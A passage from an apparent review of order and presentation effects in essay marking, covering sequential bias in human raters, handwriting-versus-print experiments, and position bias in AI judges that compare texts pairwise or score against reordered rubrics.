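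| Place in the pile | True rank (1 = worst) | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 |

The last essay is better than the first, but it gets a lower score because it follows three better essays. Fifty workers rated circles arranged in the same pattern, with size in place of quality. Twenty-five of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had rated it as smaller.

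The correction reverses the formula. The analyst multiplies each score by t + 1, rounds the result to the nearest possible rank, and inserts the item at that place among the earlier ones. For the fifth essay, 0.33 × 6 is about 2, so it goes second from the bottom, above the first essay. Without noise, this always recovers the true order.

Most raters have read essays before, so the model can represent experience as a number of extra items the rater saw before the session. The larger this number, the less the correction changes the raw ranking, but the right number is hard to choose. When the workers had seen five circles in every possible order, the raw scores already ranked the circles well on average, and the correction made the ranking worse, especially when it assumed little experience. The correction helped with the sequences of small and large circles when the analyst assumed five or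 ten extra items. Wang and Pananjady recommend treating the corrected ranking as a reason to look at a case again, not as an automatic replacement for the scores.

They also say that full-time raters of a large essay test hardly need the correction, because they have seen enough essays to know the usual range. The Chinese results give a stronger reason not to use it there. The model predicts contrast, so the correction raises the score of an essay that follows a run of strong ones. If the rater has instead assimilated the essay to those before it, its score is already too high and the correction makes the error worse.

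The model also cannot explain the decline on Canvas. When items come in random order, each is equally likely to have any rank among those seen so far, so the model's average score is 1/2 at every place in the queue. A general decline must have another cause, and Pei and colleagues suspect fatigue.

### Random order, more raters and pauses

Random order is the easiest remedy. Under alphabetical grading, a student called Young may be near the end of the queue for every assignment in a degree. If each assignment were graded in a new random order, most of the gains and losses would cancel out. Pei and colleagues recommend that Canvas and similar systems make random order the default. According to their paper, Canvas had no automatic option for this, so a grader who wanted a random order had to move between students' work by hand.

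Random order is a good remedy over many assignments, but it does much less for a student who takes an entrance examination once. Wang and Pananjady make the same point about competitions, where the organisers have to use one particular order and its effects on the result remain.

Having raters read in different orders would help within a single examination, but two raters may not be enough. In Radbruch and Schiprowski's study of grant candidates, each candidate had two interviews, each time after a different candidate, and a third evaluator scored a group discussion. Still, one extra yes vote for either of the two preceding candidates lowered the candidate's chance of a grant by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 25%. Radbruch and Schiprowski also considered reordering the candidates and flagging some assessments for the final committee to discuss. They expect such measures to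 reduce the distortion but not remove it.

Pauses seem to weaken both assimilation and contrast. In the grant interviews, the previous candidate's influence was about half as strong after a gap of an hour or more and close to zero after an overnight gap. The interviews are better evidence than Attali's data because a fixed schedule assigned candidates to time slots. But an essay rater can't wait an hour between essays, and it is unclear how much a pause of a minute or two would help.

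A lighter workload is more practical, and the Chinese researchers recommend it along with longer intervals. On Canvas, the decline depended on a student's place in each grader's own queue. If order causes the decline, dividing sixty assignments among three graders would therefore reduce the expected loss for the students graded last from 0.21 to about 0.05 standard deviations. However, the graders might differ in severity, so a university would also need to compare their standards.

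The Michigan researchers also suggest training graders to be aware of the bias, but the evidence that this works is poor. The grant programme gave its interviewers information meant to reduce the influence of the previous candidate, and it had no effect. Warnings to essay raters had also failed in 1983.

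## Experiments that change the handwriting or print but not the words

Marking essays in random order spreads order effects across students, but it doesn't help a student with bad handwriting, because every rater sees the same untidy page wherever it comes in the pile.

Ordinary marks can't show how much poor handwriting lowers a student's grade. In *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968), professors at 16 law schools graded the same 80 exam answers. The average grades correlated 0.25 with handwriting quality and 0.56 with answer length. The professors may have rewarded neatness, but the handwriting correlation would look the same if good students simply had neater handwriting.

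Researchers copy one essay in neat handwriting, in poor handwriting and sometimes in type, keeping every mistake, and have different raters score each version. In an early variant from 1927, James had teachers score four average school compositions twice, two months apart so that they would forget their first marks. Between rounds he swapped the handwriting, making the neat compositions untidy and the untidy ones neat. The neat copies scored nine points higher.

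If each group of raters sees only one format, a severe group can make that format look worse than it is. Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, dealt with this by rotating the formats among three pairs of raters. Each pair scored some essays in handwriting, others in single-spaced print and the rest in double-spaced print. A severe pair therefore lowered all three averages about equally, and no rater read the same essay twice.

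### Neat and untidy copies

*It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) combined the results of 17 papers. Nine experiments compared neat with untidy handwriting, and on average the untidy copies scored 0.76 standard deviations lower. The gap was 1.03 for essays by school pupils and 0.39 for essays by college students.

In one of the nine experiments, Chase (1968) gave trainee teachers a college essay in handwriting rated either 23 or 88 on a 100-point quality scale, and asked them to score the content. The untidy version scored 0.70 standard deviations lower. Chase also varied the spelling, and versions with 13% of the words misspelled scored as well as versions with none.

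Marshall and Powers found a smaller handwriting effect in 1969, when 70 trainee teachers scored the content of a twelfth-grade essay. Untidy handwriting lowered scores by 0.38 standard deviations, about as much as misspelling 5% of the words (0.32). Eighteen grammatical errors lowered scores by one standard deviation.

Graham and colleagues also count spelling and grammar as presentation effects, with average losses of 0.38 standard deviations for spelling errors and 0.56 for grammar errors. But these experiments change the text itself, and markers using a rubric that covers language may properly deduct marks for such errors. The deductions are harder to defend in most of these experiments, where raters were supposed to score only the content.

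In *Essay Grades* (1972), Huck and Bounds found, as they had predicted, that graders with neat handwriting marked down a nearly illegible essay and graders with messy handwriting did not. Averaged over all 34 graders, who were trainee teachers, the loss was 0.45 standard deviations. If half of them had messy handwriting and showed no bias, the neat half must have taken off about 0.9. In double marking, pairing a neat grader with a messy one would then halve the neat grader's bias. But the sample is small for comparing two kinds of grader, and Graham and colleagues say the finding needs replication.

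None of the nine experiments trained its raters, so they are closer to a teacher marking homework than to an examination. The large figure for school pupils also depends heavily on one 1929 paper, in which Sheppard ran two experiments with the same pair of copies. Those experiments supply two of the five school results and 450 of the 605 raters. Marshall and Powers also used a school essay, and their result is about the same as the college average. The difference between school and college may therefore be due more to the particular experiments than to the writers' age.

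### What a full standard deviation means

Later writers often cite the school result as a loss of a full standard deviation, but they disagree about what the loss is measured from. The figure of 1.03 is the difference between the averages for the neat and untidy copies, and it doesn't involve a copy in ordinary handwriting.

The confusion probably comes from the paper itself. Graham and colleagues write in their discussion that poor handwriting would lower a typical essay from the 50th percentile to somewhere between the 22nd and the 10th, and that good handwriting would raise its score by as much. If both statements were true, neat and untidy copies would score about two standard deviations apart, twice the gap the experiments found. If ordinary handwriting instead lies halfway between neat and untidy, poor handwriting would lower an average essay from the 50th percentile to about the 30th,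 and neat handwriting would raise it to about the 70th.

Even that may exaggerate the effect, because many of these experiments used different copies of a single essay. Their standard deviation measures how much raters disagreed about the same text, not how much students' essays differ, and raters' marks for one essay normally vary less than the marks in a whole pile. In the Chinese examination, for example, about 48% of the variance in scores did not come from differences between essays. If the same proportion held here, a loss of 1.03 of these standard deviations would be about 0.7 standard deviations of all the students' marks, which is still large and far above most of the order effects in real marking sessions.

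### Handwriting against print

In most of the experiments, printed essays scored lower than handwritten ones, although the higher marks for neat handwriting would suggest the opposite. Marshall and Powers found as early as 1969 that typed essays scored lower than even untidy handwritten ones.

To isolate the effect of handwriting or print on raters, researchers have to transcribe the same essay. They can't just compare typed exam scripts with handwritten ones from different students, because a student may write a better or worse essay on a computer. In earlier studies by Russell and others, students who were used to computers scored between 0.4 and just over 1 standard deviation higher when they could type. A student who types may therefore write a better essay and have it marked more harshly.

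ETS tested the effect of format in both directions while preparing to offer a test for new teachers on computer. Thirty-two examinees each wrote one essay by hand and one on a computer. Professional typists and copyists then converted each essay into the other format, mistakes included, and trained readers who didn't know the purpose of the study scored everything again. According to Education Week (1994), the average score fell significantly when handwritten essays were typed and rose slightly when printed essays were handwritten. Transcription alone can't explain both changes, since the scores moved in opposite directions. *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992) also reports higher scores for handwriting, whichever way the examinee first wrote the essay. It is the original report of the study that Powers and colleagues published in 1994.

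Graham and colleagues found seven comparisons of this kind, all American, and the printed versions scored lower in every one. The average difference was 0.48 standard deviations. The smallest was 0.24, in Sweedler-Brown's study of college essays, and the largest was 0.83, for the eighth-grade essays in Russell and Tao's first study. The standard deviation in these comparisons comes from many different essays, so the 0.48 is not in the same unit as the handwriting figures and may represent as many marks as they do, or more.

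*Does typing or handwriting exam responses make any difference?* (Lestari, 2024) reviews 47 studies and lists seven in which raters favoured the handwritten version of the same essays. One is Brown's 2003 study of IELTS, an English test that many universities require of foreign applicants. It found a small but significant advantage for handwriting, which was greater when the handwriting was worse. Two other studies in the review, from 2004 and 2011, found no meaningful difference.

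A larger German study, Canz, Hoffmann and Kania's *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments* (2020), found the opposite. Teams of trained raters scored 430 handwritten essays by ninth- and tenth-grade pupils, each in the original and as a typed transcript. The transcripts scored about 0.1 scale points higher for both content and style. The standardised difference is 0.21, but this is the mean difference divided by the spread of the differences between the two versions, whereas the American figures use the spread of the scores. If we assume that scores for the two versions correlated at 0.7, the German effect would be about 0.16 in the American unit, a third the size of the American effect.

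The German study has far more essays than any of the seven American comparisons, the largest of which had 80, so its result is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence also doesn't suggest that poor handwriting in the originals was the reason. If it were, the transcripts should have gained most where the handwriting was hardest to read. Canz and colleagues tested legibility, but they report only text quality and grammatical errors as changing the effect. In Brown's study, bad handwriting even increased the advantage of handwritten essays. The German effect also differed between types of text, so another set of essays might have produced a smaller advantage or none. Canz and colleagues conclude that even the direction of the effect depends on factors like these.

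Lestari points out that most of the studies are at least 20 years old and that markers' expectations of typed work may have changed since. The dates give this some support, since handwritten essays scored higher in most studies up to 2004, neither format had an advantage in 2011, and printed essays scored higher in 2020. But Peacock reported as early as 1988 that weak essays scored higher in print, and the later studies also differ in country, age group and training. Testing the explanation would require repeating one of the American experiments with today's teachers.

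### Why print lost marks

When Russell and Tao interviewed their raters, all of them said print was easier to read, and most said they noticed more mistakes in it. Four felt closer to students whose handwriting they could see, and one of them took crossings-out as a sign that the student had tried hard. Five said they had to keep reminding themselves that the printed essays were not final drafts. These answers are weak evidence, because at first no rater reported using different standards, and they offered their reasons only after hearing about the effect.

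The easiest explanation to test is that mistakes are more visible in print. In a second experiment, Russell and Tao had two readers mark every error they noticed in 30 essays, some in handwriting and some in print. The readers found an average of 8.2 spelling errors per essay in print and 4.7 in handwriting, so they missed over 40% of the spelling errors in the handwritten essays. They also found about four times as many confusing passages in print.

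A follow-up study, *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores* (Russell and Tao, 2004), tested how much the errors mattered. It used 60 eighth-grade essays, each presented in handwriting and in three printed versions, including one with the spelling corrected and one in a font that looked like cursive handwriting. Two raters scored each version for ideas and language, and their marks summed to a total between 4 and 20. Eight raters had only the usual training, and four had extra training about the presentation effect.

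| Version | Training | Ideas (max. 12) | Language (max. 8) | Total (max. 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | Usual | 8.85 | 6.45 | 15.30 |
| Plain print | Usual | 8.03 | 5.98 | 14.02 |
| Plain print, spelling corrected | Usual | 8.37 | 6.47 | 14.83 |
| Handwriting-like font | Usual | 9.10 | 6.65 | 15.75 |
| Handwriting | Extra | 8.78 | 6.28 | 15.07 |
| Plain print | Extra | 8.73 | 6.48 | 15.22 |

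Essays scored 1.28 marks lower in plain print than in handwriting. Correcting the spelling recovered 0.81 of those marks, though this gain was not statistically significant. Hiding spelling errors should have a smaller effect than correcting them, because handwriting hides only some. If it hides about 43% of them, as in the earlier experiment, and each visible error lowers the mark by the same amount, hidden spelling errors would explain about 0.35 marks, roughly a quarter of the gap. Hidden mistakes in punctuation and capital letters may explain some of the rest.

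Correcting the spelling closed the whole gap in marks for language, the category that includes spelling. The ideas were the same in every version, yet their marks fell by 0.82 in plain print, and correcting the spelling recovered less than half of that. This suggests that the raters either let visible mistakes affect their view of the ideas or expected more of printed text in general.

Apparent length explains little of the advantage that handwritten essays have over printed ones. A handwritten essay usually covers more paper than the same essay in print, and the ETS researchers suspected that it looked like more work. Russell and Tao therefore also tried double-spaced print in a larger type size. The average total rose from 12.8 to 13.1 in grade four and from 13.9 to 14.0 in grade eight, but fell from 13.9 to 13.0 in grade ten. None of these changes was significant, and the handwritten versions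 still scored well above the printed ones, with averages between 14.8 and 16.1.

Visible revision is harder to rule out as an explanation. Converting a handwritten essay into print removes its crossings-out, but copying clean print by hand doesn't add any. If readers reward such signs of effort, essays should lose more marks when converted to print than they gain when converted to handwriting. The ETS scores showed this pattern, but with 32 examinees, the difference could also be due to chance.

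The model essays in Russell and Tao's studies may have contributed too. The raters learned the scale from model essays supplied by the state of Massachusetts, which were all handwritten, and kept them beside them while scoring. A printed essay with eight visible spelling errors would look weak next to a handwritten model whose errors are partly hidden. During the scoring, one rater said it would have helped to see models in both formats.

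These experiments measure the gap between the handwritten and printed scores, but they don't show which score is more accurate. That depends on what the examination is supposed to measure. If the rubric covers spelling, a rater who misses 40% of the errors in the handwritten version is too generous, and the lower score for print may be more accurate.

### Hard to read or careless-looking

An untidy page can lower an essay's mark in two ways. The rater may be unable to read some words, and so miss a good point or lose track of an argument. Or the rater may read every word easily and still think less of the essay because it looks careless. Sheppard described something like both in 1929, when he suggested that some teachers give up partway or take one look and award the grade they think the pupil deserves, while others read to the end and judge the answer less kindly.

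The evidence for the second mechanism is better. In a 1979 experiment by Bull and Stevens, 48 teachers scored essays in either neat or poor handwriting. The essays in poor handwriting scored 0.54 standard deviations lower, even though they were legible.

Text that is hard to read has less predictable effects. The handwriting-like font in Russell and Tao's follow-up got the highest scores, although four of the eight raters complained that it was very hard to read. One wrote that they could only scan those essays for predictable features, and two others tended to score them on general impression. The font was also larger than the plain one and looked more personal, so the difficulty may not have raised the scores, but it clearly didn't lower them much. In Brown's IELTS study, raters made more critical comments as the handwriting got worse, but gave higher marks. They may have made allowances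 for the handwriting or missed mistakes.

In another 1979 experiment, Chase told raters beforehand whether the student was a high or a low achiever. This information influenced the scores more when the handwriting was hard to read. Raters who can't read a text properly seem to rely more on what they already know about the student, which would help students with a good reputation and hurt those with a bad one. Chase found almost no average effect of handwriting (0.07 standard deviations in favour of the untidy copies), perhaps because these gains and losses cancelled out.

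Huck and Bounds's result fits either mechanism. People with messy handwriting may be better at reading it, or they may be less likely to think a messy writer is careless. Print doesn't settle the question either, because it is both easy to read and tidy, yet it lost marks in America. Raters seem to judge print differently, expecting a finished piece of work and seeing every fault in it.

To separate the mechanisms, an experimenter would need to vary them independently, for example with a neat script that is hard to read and a clear one full of blots and crossings-out. None of these studies did so. The distinction matters in practice, because a rater can learn to disregard untidiness but can't score words that nobody can make out. (An AI judge that reads typed text meets neither problem, though one that reads a photograph of the page may also misread it.)

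### Training, spacing and transcription

Double spacing is easy to apply, but it had no reliable effect when Russell and Tao tried it alone. The ETS researchers combined it with new training for a fresh group of readers, whom they told that format affected scores and instructed to apply the same criteria to both formats. According to Farnum and colleagues, the score gap between handwritten and printed essays shrank by about 25%. Given Russell and Tao's result, the training probably accounts for most of that reduction. Graham and colleagues cite this study as one where training eliminated the effect, but about three-quarters of the gap remained. Farnum and colleagues judged the remaining gap too small to affect many decisions about who could teach, but still recommended checking for it during live scoring.

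In Russell and Tao's follow-up, raters given extra training heard about the earlier research and compared the same essays in handwriting and print to see how the length and the mistakes seemed to change. They then scored four essays in both formats and discussed why their marks differed. The trainers also advised them to keep a mental count of errors and to think about what was influencing them before settling on a score. These raters gave print 0.15 marks more than handwriting, while raters with the usual training gave print 1.28 marks less than handwriting. Nearly all the difference between the groups came from higher marks for print.

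Russell and Tao say that the training eliminated the effect. But only four raters took it, and the published test result does not rule out a remaining loss of about 0.8 marks. The training may also have reduced agreement between raters. The two raters of a handwritten essay gave exactly the same total 27% of the time after the extra training, against 47% in the group with the usual training. This difference could simply reflect who was in each small group, but an exam board would want to check before adopting the method.

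This is still a better result than that of warnings against contrast effects, which failed with both essay raters and interviewers. The reason may be that a bias against print is easier to correct. Raters can see whether an essay is in print, and because print lost marks on average in these studies, they can compensate by marking it a little more generously. To correct for contrast, they would have to remember how good the last few essays were and work out how far those essays had moved the present mark. Practice on the same text in two formats may also teach more than a warning does. But generosity towards print is only right if the rater was too harsh before, and in Germany the same training would have widened the gap.

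If every essay is transcribed into print, there is no need to know whether raters favour handwriting or print. All the essays appear in the same typeface, and no rater can favour neat handwriting. Transcription also seems to help raters agree. In a study by H. Lee that Lestari describes, raters gave exactly the same score to 64% of handwritten essays and 79% of transcribed ones. Transcripts can be very accurate. When Russell and Tao's team rechecked 3,524 words, they found three errors, two of them misspellings that the typist had accidentally corrected.

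Transcribing essays takes a lot of work. Russell and Tao had every transcript compared word by word with the original and then checked again by a second person, which they consider infeasible for large testing programmes. Canz and colleagues mention that transcription also saves rating time, because raters need longer for essays that are hard to read. Transcription keeps an essay's mistakes and makes them equally visible for every writer, which is an advantage if the rubric includes spelling and a disadvantage if raters let spelling affect their judgement of the ideas. When only the content counts, Graham and colleagues suggest correcting the mistakes as well, as researchers often do, though they expect most examiners to find this too expensive.

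Powers and Farnum (1997), in *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, again found a slight advantage for handwriting. It made no difference whether raters read on screen or on paper, which makes sense because a scan preserves the handwriting.

Exam boards that offer both formats mostly rely on training to limit bias. Cambridge Assessment's *Handwriting versus typing exam scripts* says that markers should know about the risk of bias, and that Cambridge's own markers will learn to mark digital exams alongside paper ones. Lestari also recommends training, but notes that few studies have tested it. There is little evidence from real examinations. *On screen assessment and mode effects*, a review on the British government's website, found only four sources with data from high-stakes examinations for students of about GCSE and A level age.

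## Experiments that swap the order of what AI judges see

Bad handwriting can't affect an AI judge that reads typed text, but the order of the texts might, since in pairwise judging one has to come first in the prompt. To test this, researchers have the judge compare the same two texts in both orders. If the judge picks a different text after the swap, something besides the writing affected its verdict. Running each order in a fresh context keeps the first verdict from influencing the second.

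### Flip rates and first-place shares

Researchers measure the results in two main ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge changes its verdict after the swap. The first-place share is the share of verdicts, across both orders, that favour the text shown first. It should be 50%, because each text comes first once. The flip rate doesn't show which position the judge favours, because it is 100% both for a judge that always picks the first text and for one that always picks the second. The first-place share is 100% for the former and zero for the latter.

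The flip rate doesn't separate favouritism from inconsistency. When two texts are equally good, an unbiased judge that picks at random flips on half of the pairs. A position term of 0.4, which gives the first text 60% of the wins, raises the flip rate only to 52%. If the better text leads by 2 on the log-odds scale, an unbiased judge still flips 21% of the time. These figures follow from the Bradley–Terry model if the two verdicts are independent. Researchers usually lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to reduce chance flips.

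In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported that an AI judge's verdict could change when two answers swapped places. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench, also described this position bias and proposed judging every pair in both orders.

### Pairs of essays

*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) provides the evidence closest to human marking. It tested pairwise judging on two collections of essays that people had already scored, ASAP, written by school students, and TOEFL11, written by non-native speakers taking an English test. The judge saw the essay task, the rubric and two essays, explained its reasoning, and then chose an essay or declared a tie. It judged 5,000 random pairs in both orders, at a temperature of 0.1.

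If the two verdicts agreed, Shibata and Miyamura kept the verdict, and otherwise they counted the pair as a tie. A small neural network then turned the results into essay scores. They measured agreement with the human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance agreement.

| Judge | Flip rate, ASAP | Flip rate, TOEFL11 | Change in kappa from the correction, ASAP | Change in kappa from the correction, TOEFL11 |
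|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 51.4% | +0.006 | +0.026 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% | 39.0% | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 23.8% | +0.009 | +0.005 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 10.5% | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 17.0% | +0.004 | −0.003 |

Mistral-7B changed its verdict on more than half of the TOEFL11 pairs, so a single verdict from it was poor evidence of which essay was better. The OpenAI models flipped much less often. The flip rates don't show whether the models favoured the first essay or the second. All five models date from 2023 and 2024.

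Correcting for order improved agreement with the human scores by only 0.006 on average, even though between a tenth and a half of the verdicts had depended on order. This is probably because Shibata and Miyamura drew the pairs at random, in either order, so each essay came first about half the time even without the correction. The effect of position therefore mostly averaged out over many comparisons, much as random reading order spreads sequential effects across students.

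The correction also took twice as many model calls. GPT-4o's agreement with the human scores rose with the number of comparisons, so a developer might gain as much by using the extra calls to compare new pairs. But someone with only two texts to compare can't average over many pairs.

### Why recent results conflict

Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether position bias is still a problem. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost none in five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The judges saw 50 pairs of identical answers and could declare a tie. The shares of verdicts for the first and second answers never differed by more than 0.04, or two pairs out of 50. Soumik suggests that better training has removed the bias.

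Identical answers are an easy test, however, because a judge can notice that they are the same and call a tie, even if it strongly favours one position when the texts differ. On MT-Bench, where the answers differ, Soumik used the same rule as Shibata and Miyamura, and 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts ended as ties. Some of these may have been ties in both orders, but a more detailed prompt reduced the share to 12.5%, which Soumik attributes to fewer disagreements between the two orders.

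*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a strong preference for the first answer. GPT-4o-mini compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, and answer A won most of the trials on 21 questions (p = 0.024). With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, A won most of the trials on 17 questions, which could easily be chance.

It is unclear what A means. The paper describes A both as the answer shown first and as the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, but it also says that the order varied at random between trials. If A meant the answer shown first, a judge that preferred the better answer regardless of position would have chosen A in about half of the trials. Yet on at least 15 of the 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in at least 48 of the 50 trials. Under that reading, it would have had to pick the same position almost every time, regardless of which answer was there.

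More probably, A was always GPT-4o-mini's own answer, or that answer always appeared in the same position. In the first case, the 21 wins are not evidence of position bias. In the second, we can't separate the effect of position from any preference the model has for its own writing. Yagubyan acknowledges that preference as a possible explanation.

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges compare pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries, in both orders and at a temperature of zero. They found a strong preference for the summary shown second. The table covers only pairs where order affected the verdict.

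| Judge | First text both times | Second text both times | Other changes | Second text's share of the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 64.2% |

GPT-4o-mini appears in both of the last two studies and seems to favour opposite places.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved very differently on the same summaries, so one model's results are a poor guide to another's. Soumik also cites a 2026 benchmark, JudgeSense, in which eight of nine judges tended to answer "A" whatever the texts were.

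Position bias also depends on how close the two answers are in quality, as the pairwise formula predicts. A 2025 study by Shi and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues cite, found this too. Identical texts are a special case because the judge can declare a tie instead of choosing.

The size of a judge's order bias depends on which pairs are counted. Zhang and colleagues leave out ties and pairs on which the judge chose the same text in both orders. If the three judges saw 1,000 pairs, the number used in another of their analyses of SummEval, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever text came second in both orders on 79% of all pairs, GPT-4o-mini on 27% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 7%. DeepSeek's 64% in Zhang and colleagues' counts would then be only about 0.03 on Soumik's scale, within the range that Soumik calls negligible. Claude Haiku 4.5 would score about 0.79 on that scale, so its preference for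 the second text would be large on either measure.

### Order inside the rubric

To measure position bias, Xu and colleagues listed the score options of a five-point rubric in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. Across the ten orders, a judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time, regardless of the quality of the texts.

On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option in the list 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. Each of these models behaved similarly on the other three datasets. Changing the number of score options to two, three or nine didn't remove the bias, although for five of the six judges it was weakest with three or five options.

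A judge that favours the last option in a rubric will be too lenient if the scores are listed from 1 to 5, and too severe if they are listed from 5 to 1. Shifting every score by the same amount wouldn't change how the texts rank, but it could change which ones reach a fixed pass mark.

The order of the rubric changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may only have broken ties rather than corrected mistakes. With whole-number scores and one fixed order, several answers can share the top score, and averaging over ten orders will often separate them.

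Averaging over the ten orders improved the correlation with human scores in eight of twelve combinations of judge and dataset, and made none detectably worse. For GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval, the correlation rose by 0.083. The baseline was ten judgments in the usual order, but at a temperature of zero these repeats give nearly the same score, so part of the gain comes from averaging ten somewhat different judgments. Xu and colleagues draw the same conclusion, because ten random orders worked about as well as the carefully balanced set. For the judges that improved, three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit.

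One experiment rotated the order of six criteria for stories and four for summaries, keeping each criterion's scale the same. Changing the order shifted the scores, possibly because the model writes its scores one after another, so it has the earlier scores in its context when it writes the later ones.

A thesis at Michigan State University examines the same question in people, namely whether a category's place in a rubric changes how much attention raters give it and how they score it. The remedy used for AI judges would be awkward for human raters, who learn a rubric before they start and would have to find their way around a reordered one for every essay. An examination board could instead give raters differently ordered rubrics and average their marks, which would partly cancel any effects of order.

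### What an order swap removes and what it costs

Judging a pair in both orders gives each text one turn in the favoured place, so neither has an advantage overall, but it doesn't restore the verdicts an unbiased judge would give. Suppose the better text leads by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. The table shows, for different position terms, how often that text wins and how often the verdicts in the two orders agree.

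| Position term | Wins from first place | Wins from second place | Average | Both verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% | 10% |

With a position term of 1, the better text's win rate averaged over both orders is 0.60, close to the unbiased 0.62. With a position term of 3, it falls to 0.52, which barely distinguishes the better text from the worse one. Averaging cancels the favouritism, but little information about quality remains because the judge nearly always chose by position.

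The pairs on which the two verdicts agree are still useful. In this example the better text wins 73% of them, whatever the size of the position term, because the term helps a text in one order and hurts it equally in the other, so it cancels. But with a position term of 3, a developer would need about 990 pairs to get 100 with matching verdicts, compared with about 190 for an unbiased judge.

The rule for handling disagreements between the two orders also matters. On MT-Bench, Soumik found that judging each pair in both orders, and recording a tie when the verdicts disagreed, raised agreement with human preferences by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. Only the largest gain was statistically significant, and it lost significance after correction for the number of tests. On LLMBar, agreement fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points. LLMBar pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one, so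 a tie is always wrong there, whereas people sometimes declared ties on MT-Bench.

Breaking the LLMBar ties by coin toss would, on average, restore the accuracy of a single call in random order, so the loss comes from the tie rule. A developer who needs a winner could avoid the loss by sending disagreements to another judge, as the Chinese examination sent large disagreements to a third rater.

### Estimating the order effect

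Cai and colleagues estimate the order effect along with the quality of the texts, rather than averaging it out. In their version of the pairwise formula, each judge has its own quality scores for the texts and its own position term, which measures the order effect.

In the example with a position term of 1, the better text's log-odds of winning are 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. Half the sum of these is 0.5, the quality difference, and half the gap between them is 1, the position term. In practice the judge gives verdicts instead of probabilities, so the method needs many comparisons to estimate both quantities.

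Zhang and colleagues use the same idea in a model that also allows ties. Their coefficient counts double in the log-odds, so their estimate of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 equals −4.7 on the scale used here. At that value, if forced to choose between two equally good summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the first less than 1% of the time. The equivalent figure for GPT-4o-mini is −1.14, so it would pick the first about 24% of the time.

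Averaging the win rates would understate the quality differences, and by varying proportions. With an order term of 3, a true lead of 1 shrinks to about 0.20 and a lead of 2 to about 0.54. So if text A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the averaged results put A ahead of C by more than the two smaller leads combined. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit all three results, which is why Cai and colleagues keep the order term in the model.

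The method doesn't need every pair in both orders. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. If we add the log-odds that the first text wins in each comparison, the quality scores cancel and three times the order term remains. The method can't estimate the order term if a developer always puts an old system's answer first and compares each new system only with the old one, because those comparisons don't form a loop.

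Cai and colleagues tested this on three collections of human preferences, using five judges that were sensitive to order. When only 5% of the comparisons appeared in the reverse order, a method that ignored order predicted human choices much worse. The versions with an order term stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose only by position. Reversing a small share of comparisons may be enough to correct for order, and it requires far fewer judgments than judging every pair twice.

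Using one order term per judge is still a simplification, because a judge might favour the first text in one kind of task and the second in another, and a single number would hide both preferences. Cai and colleagues leave richer models of position and ties to future work.

### Left and right in comparative judgement

Cai and colleagues model the effect of answer order for each AI judge, but their formula for human comparisons leaves it out. If people favour the answer on the left, or the one they read first, that preference becomes part of the human standard that the method adjusts the AI judges to match.

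The same preference could affect comparative judgement, where people choose between two scripts. The human experiments described so far can't show whether it does, because their raters scored one piece of work at a time. The human data in *BayesJudge* can't either, because people scored the summaries and Zhang and colleagues later turned the scores into pairs.

An examination board could test for a preference for one side by showing the same pairs to two groups of people, with the scripts on opposite sides for each group. A small preference would do little harm if the software placed the scripts at random. Suppose the left-hand script won 55% of the time when two scripts were equally good, which corresponds to a position term of 0.2. A script that led by 0.5 on the same scale would then win 62.1% of its comparisons on average, instead of 62.2%. But if the software always put the alphabetically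 earlier candidate on the left, the same students would benefit every time, as they did with alphabetical grading on Canvas.

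## Experiments that give AI judges a history of earlier items

In an order-swap experiment, the judge sees each comparison without any of the earlier ones. Many developers instead send the instructions once and have the judge score many items, because this is cheaper. The earlier items then stay in the prompt, where they can influence later scores.

### Where the history comes from

A developer can put many items in one prompt and ask for all the scores at once. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) includes such a prompt, with numbered student answers and an instruction to grade each one independently. All the answers are in the prompt before the judge writes its first score, so a later answer could affect the score of an earlier one. The closest human equivalent is a rater who reads a whole pile before marking any of it.

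Alternatively, the developer sends the items one at a time in a single conversation. This is closest to an ordinary marking session, except that the prompt contains the full text of earlier essays, which human raters remember only roughly.

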